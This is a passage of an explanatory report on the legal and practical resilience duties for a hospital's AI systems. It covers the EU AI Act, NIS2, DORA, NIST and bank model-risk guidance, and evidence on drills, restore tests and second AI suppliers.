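European law treats accidents and attacks on AI in separate paragraphs. The AI Act's rule on robustness and security, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 15*, applies to *high-risk* systems, meaning those in sensitive uses that the Act lists or in certain regulated products. Under Article 15(4), these systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults inside the system or in its surroundings. Developers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this, but they can choose whether to include redundancy with backup or fail-safe plans.

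A backup plan and a fail-safe plan do different things. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that safely interrupt a system when something abnormal happens. A fail-safe plan suits the hospital's corrupted model, because stopping it would be better than letting it continue. During a provider outage, the model has already stopped, so only a backup helps.

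Article 15(5) covers outsiders who exploit a weakness to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, developers must be able to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The ransomware attack does not fit this paragraph well because the criminals attacked the hospital's ordinary servers rather than the model. Neither paragraph mentions staff leaving, although "organisational measures" could include training a replacement.

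These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. The National Law Review includes medical devices among these products. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a stand-alone high-risk use, but triage software can also be a medical device, so its provider should prepare for the December 2027 date.

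Article 15 sets requirements for the system itself, so meeting them is mainly the developer's responsibility. The hospital has other duties under the Act, such as monitoring the system and suspending its use if it may be dangerous. The hospital's planning duties come mostly from the NIS2 Directive (2022), the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors, which covers medium-sized and large healthcare providers. Article 21 of NIS2 requires an all-hazards approach that protects both computer systems and their physical surroundings. The required measures include backups, disaster recovery, crisis management and the security of suppliers. NIS2 therefore fits the hospital's four emergencies better than the AI Act does, although it doesn't set an RTO or a minimum number of people who must know a system.

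The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to financial firms, is more specific about suppliers. A bank must have an exit plan for every outside computing service that supports a critical or important function. The plan must cover the supplier's failure, a decline in quality and the end of the contract, and the bank must test it sufficiently. Banks that restore backups on their own systems must also use equipment separate from the original, which helps if an intruder is still in the original system. The hospital isn't subject to DORA but could copy both rules. An exit plan would have helped Windsurf when it lost most of its direct access to Claude.

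NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), which is voluntary guidance in the United States, recommends that organisations prepare for failures in high-risk AI systems or data supplied by other companies. It also recommends making named people responsible for switching off a system that behaves wrongly. The framework is broad enough to cover both accidents and attacks, but it leaves the details to each organisation.

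Bank regulators have dealt with dependence on individuals for longer, mainly by asking for good documentation. The American guidance of 2011 called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked, and for contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced it in April, drops both provisions, though it says that documentation can support continuity of operations. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, and supervisors will not criticize banks merely for departing from it.

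*Guideline E-23*, from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI. OSFI expects institutions to employ people with the necessary skills, document how to set up and run each model, and record which experts' judgement influenced the results. The guideline lists contingency planning as one way to control the remaining risk.

A British standard comes closest to testing whether a model depends on one person. According to Grant Thornton's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, regulators already expected banks to document their stress-test models well enough for an independent outsider to understand and, in principle, replicate the results. An organisation could turn this into a drill by giving the documents to someone from another team and asking them to replicate the results. Success would not prove that this person could repair the model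 during an outage.

### Evidence on drills, restore tests and second suppliers

According to NIST, drills train the people who will have to act, check that equipment works and expose gaps in the plan. These are sensible reasons to expect a benefit, but the benefit is harder to measure. An organisation that practises often probably also has more staff and better equipment, so a faster recovery would not show that practice had caused it.

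Some of the clearest measurements concern machines. When engineers caused failures on purpose, Meta's diagnostic tool nearly always found the right server. This doesn't show how the engineers themselves would respond to an unplanned failure.

Realistic drills might have found the weaknesses behind some real outages. A full-scale practice move between regions could have revealed before 23 July 2026 that a supplier's protection against attacks would block OpenAI's traffic, while a tabletop discussion probably would not have. Before the South Korean data-centre fire, trying to restart a whole service elsewhere would have exposed the lack of a second site, which a check that the backup copies were readable would have missed. These cases are only suggestive, because it is easier to design the right drill once the failure is known.

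Backup generators kept major banks' data centres running through the Iberian blackout of April 2025. The banks could not have known beforehand that every generator would start, so regular tests under full load are worthwhile.

One successful restore test is weak evidence that backups restore reliably. If half of all attempts failed, a hospital that tested once a year would still have a 50% chance of seeing a success that year. After 12 successes in a row, it could be 95% confident that fewer than about 22% of attempts fail. After 52 in a row, or a year of weekly tests, that figure would fall to about 6%. The calculation assumes that nothing important changes between tests. The tests also need to include older copies, since the hospital would use those after an attack.

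The evidence on whether a second supplier helps is mixed. On 3 September 2026, switching from Claude to Grok would hardly have helped the hospital, but a connection to OpenAI's models would probably have kept working. One day is too little evidence to judge which pair of suppliers is more reliable in general. The hospital could learn more by recording every failure of both services for a year, including those too short for a public report, and by testing both models on the same past cases to see whether the backup's advice is good enough for patients.

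A group of hospitals could measure the value of drills in a similar way. It could choose half of its hospitals at random to practise every three months, then simulate an unannounced outage at every hospital in the group, with extra nurses present to protect patients. The difference in recovery times between the two halves would show how much the practice helped with that kind of outage. The result would be less useful for predicting recovery from ransomware, because no simulation can safely reproduce several days without a hospital's network.
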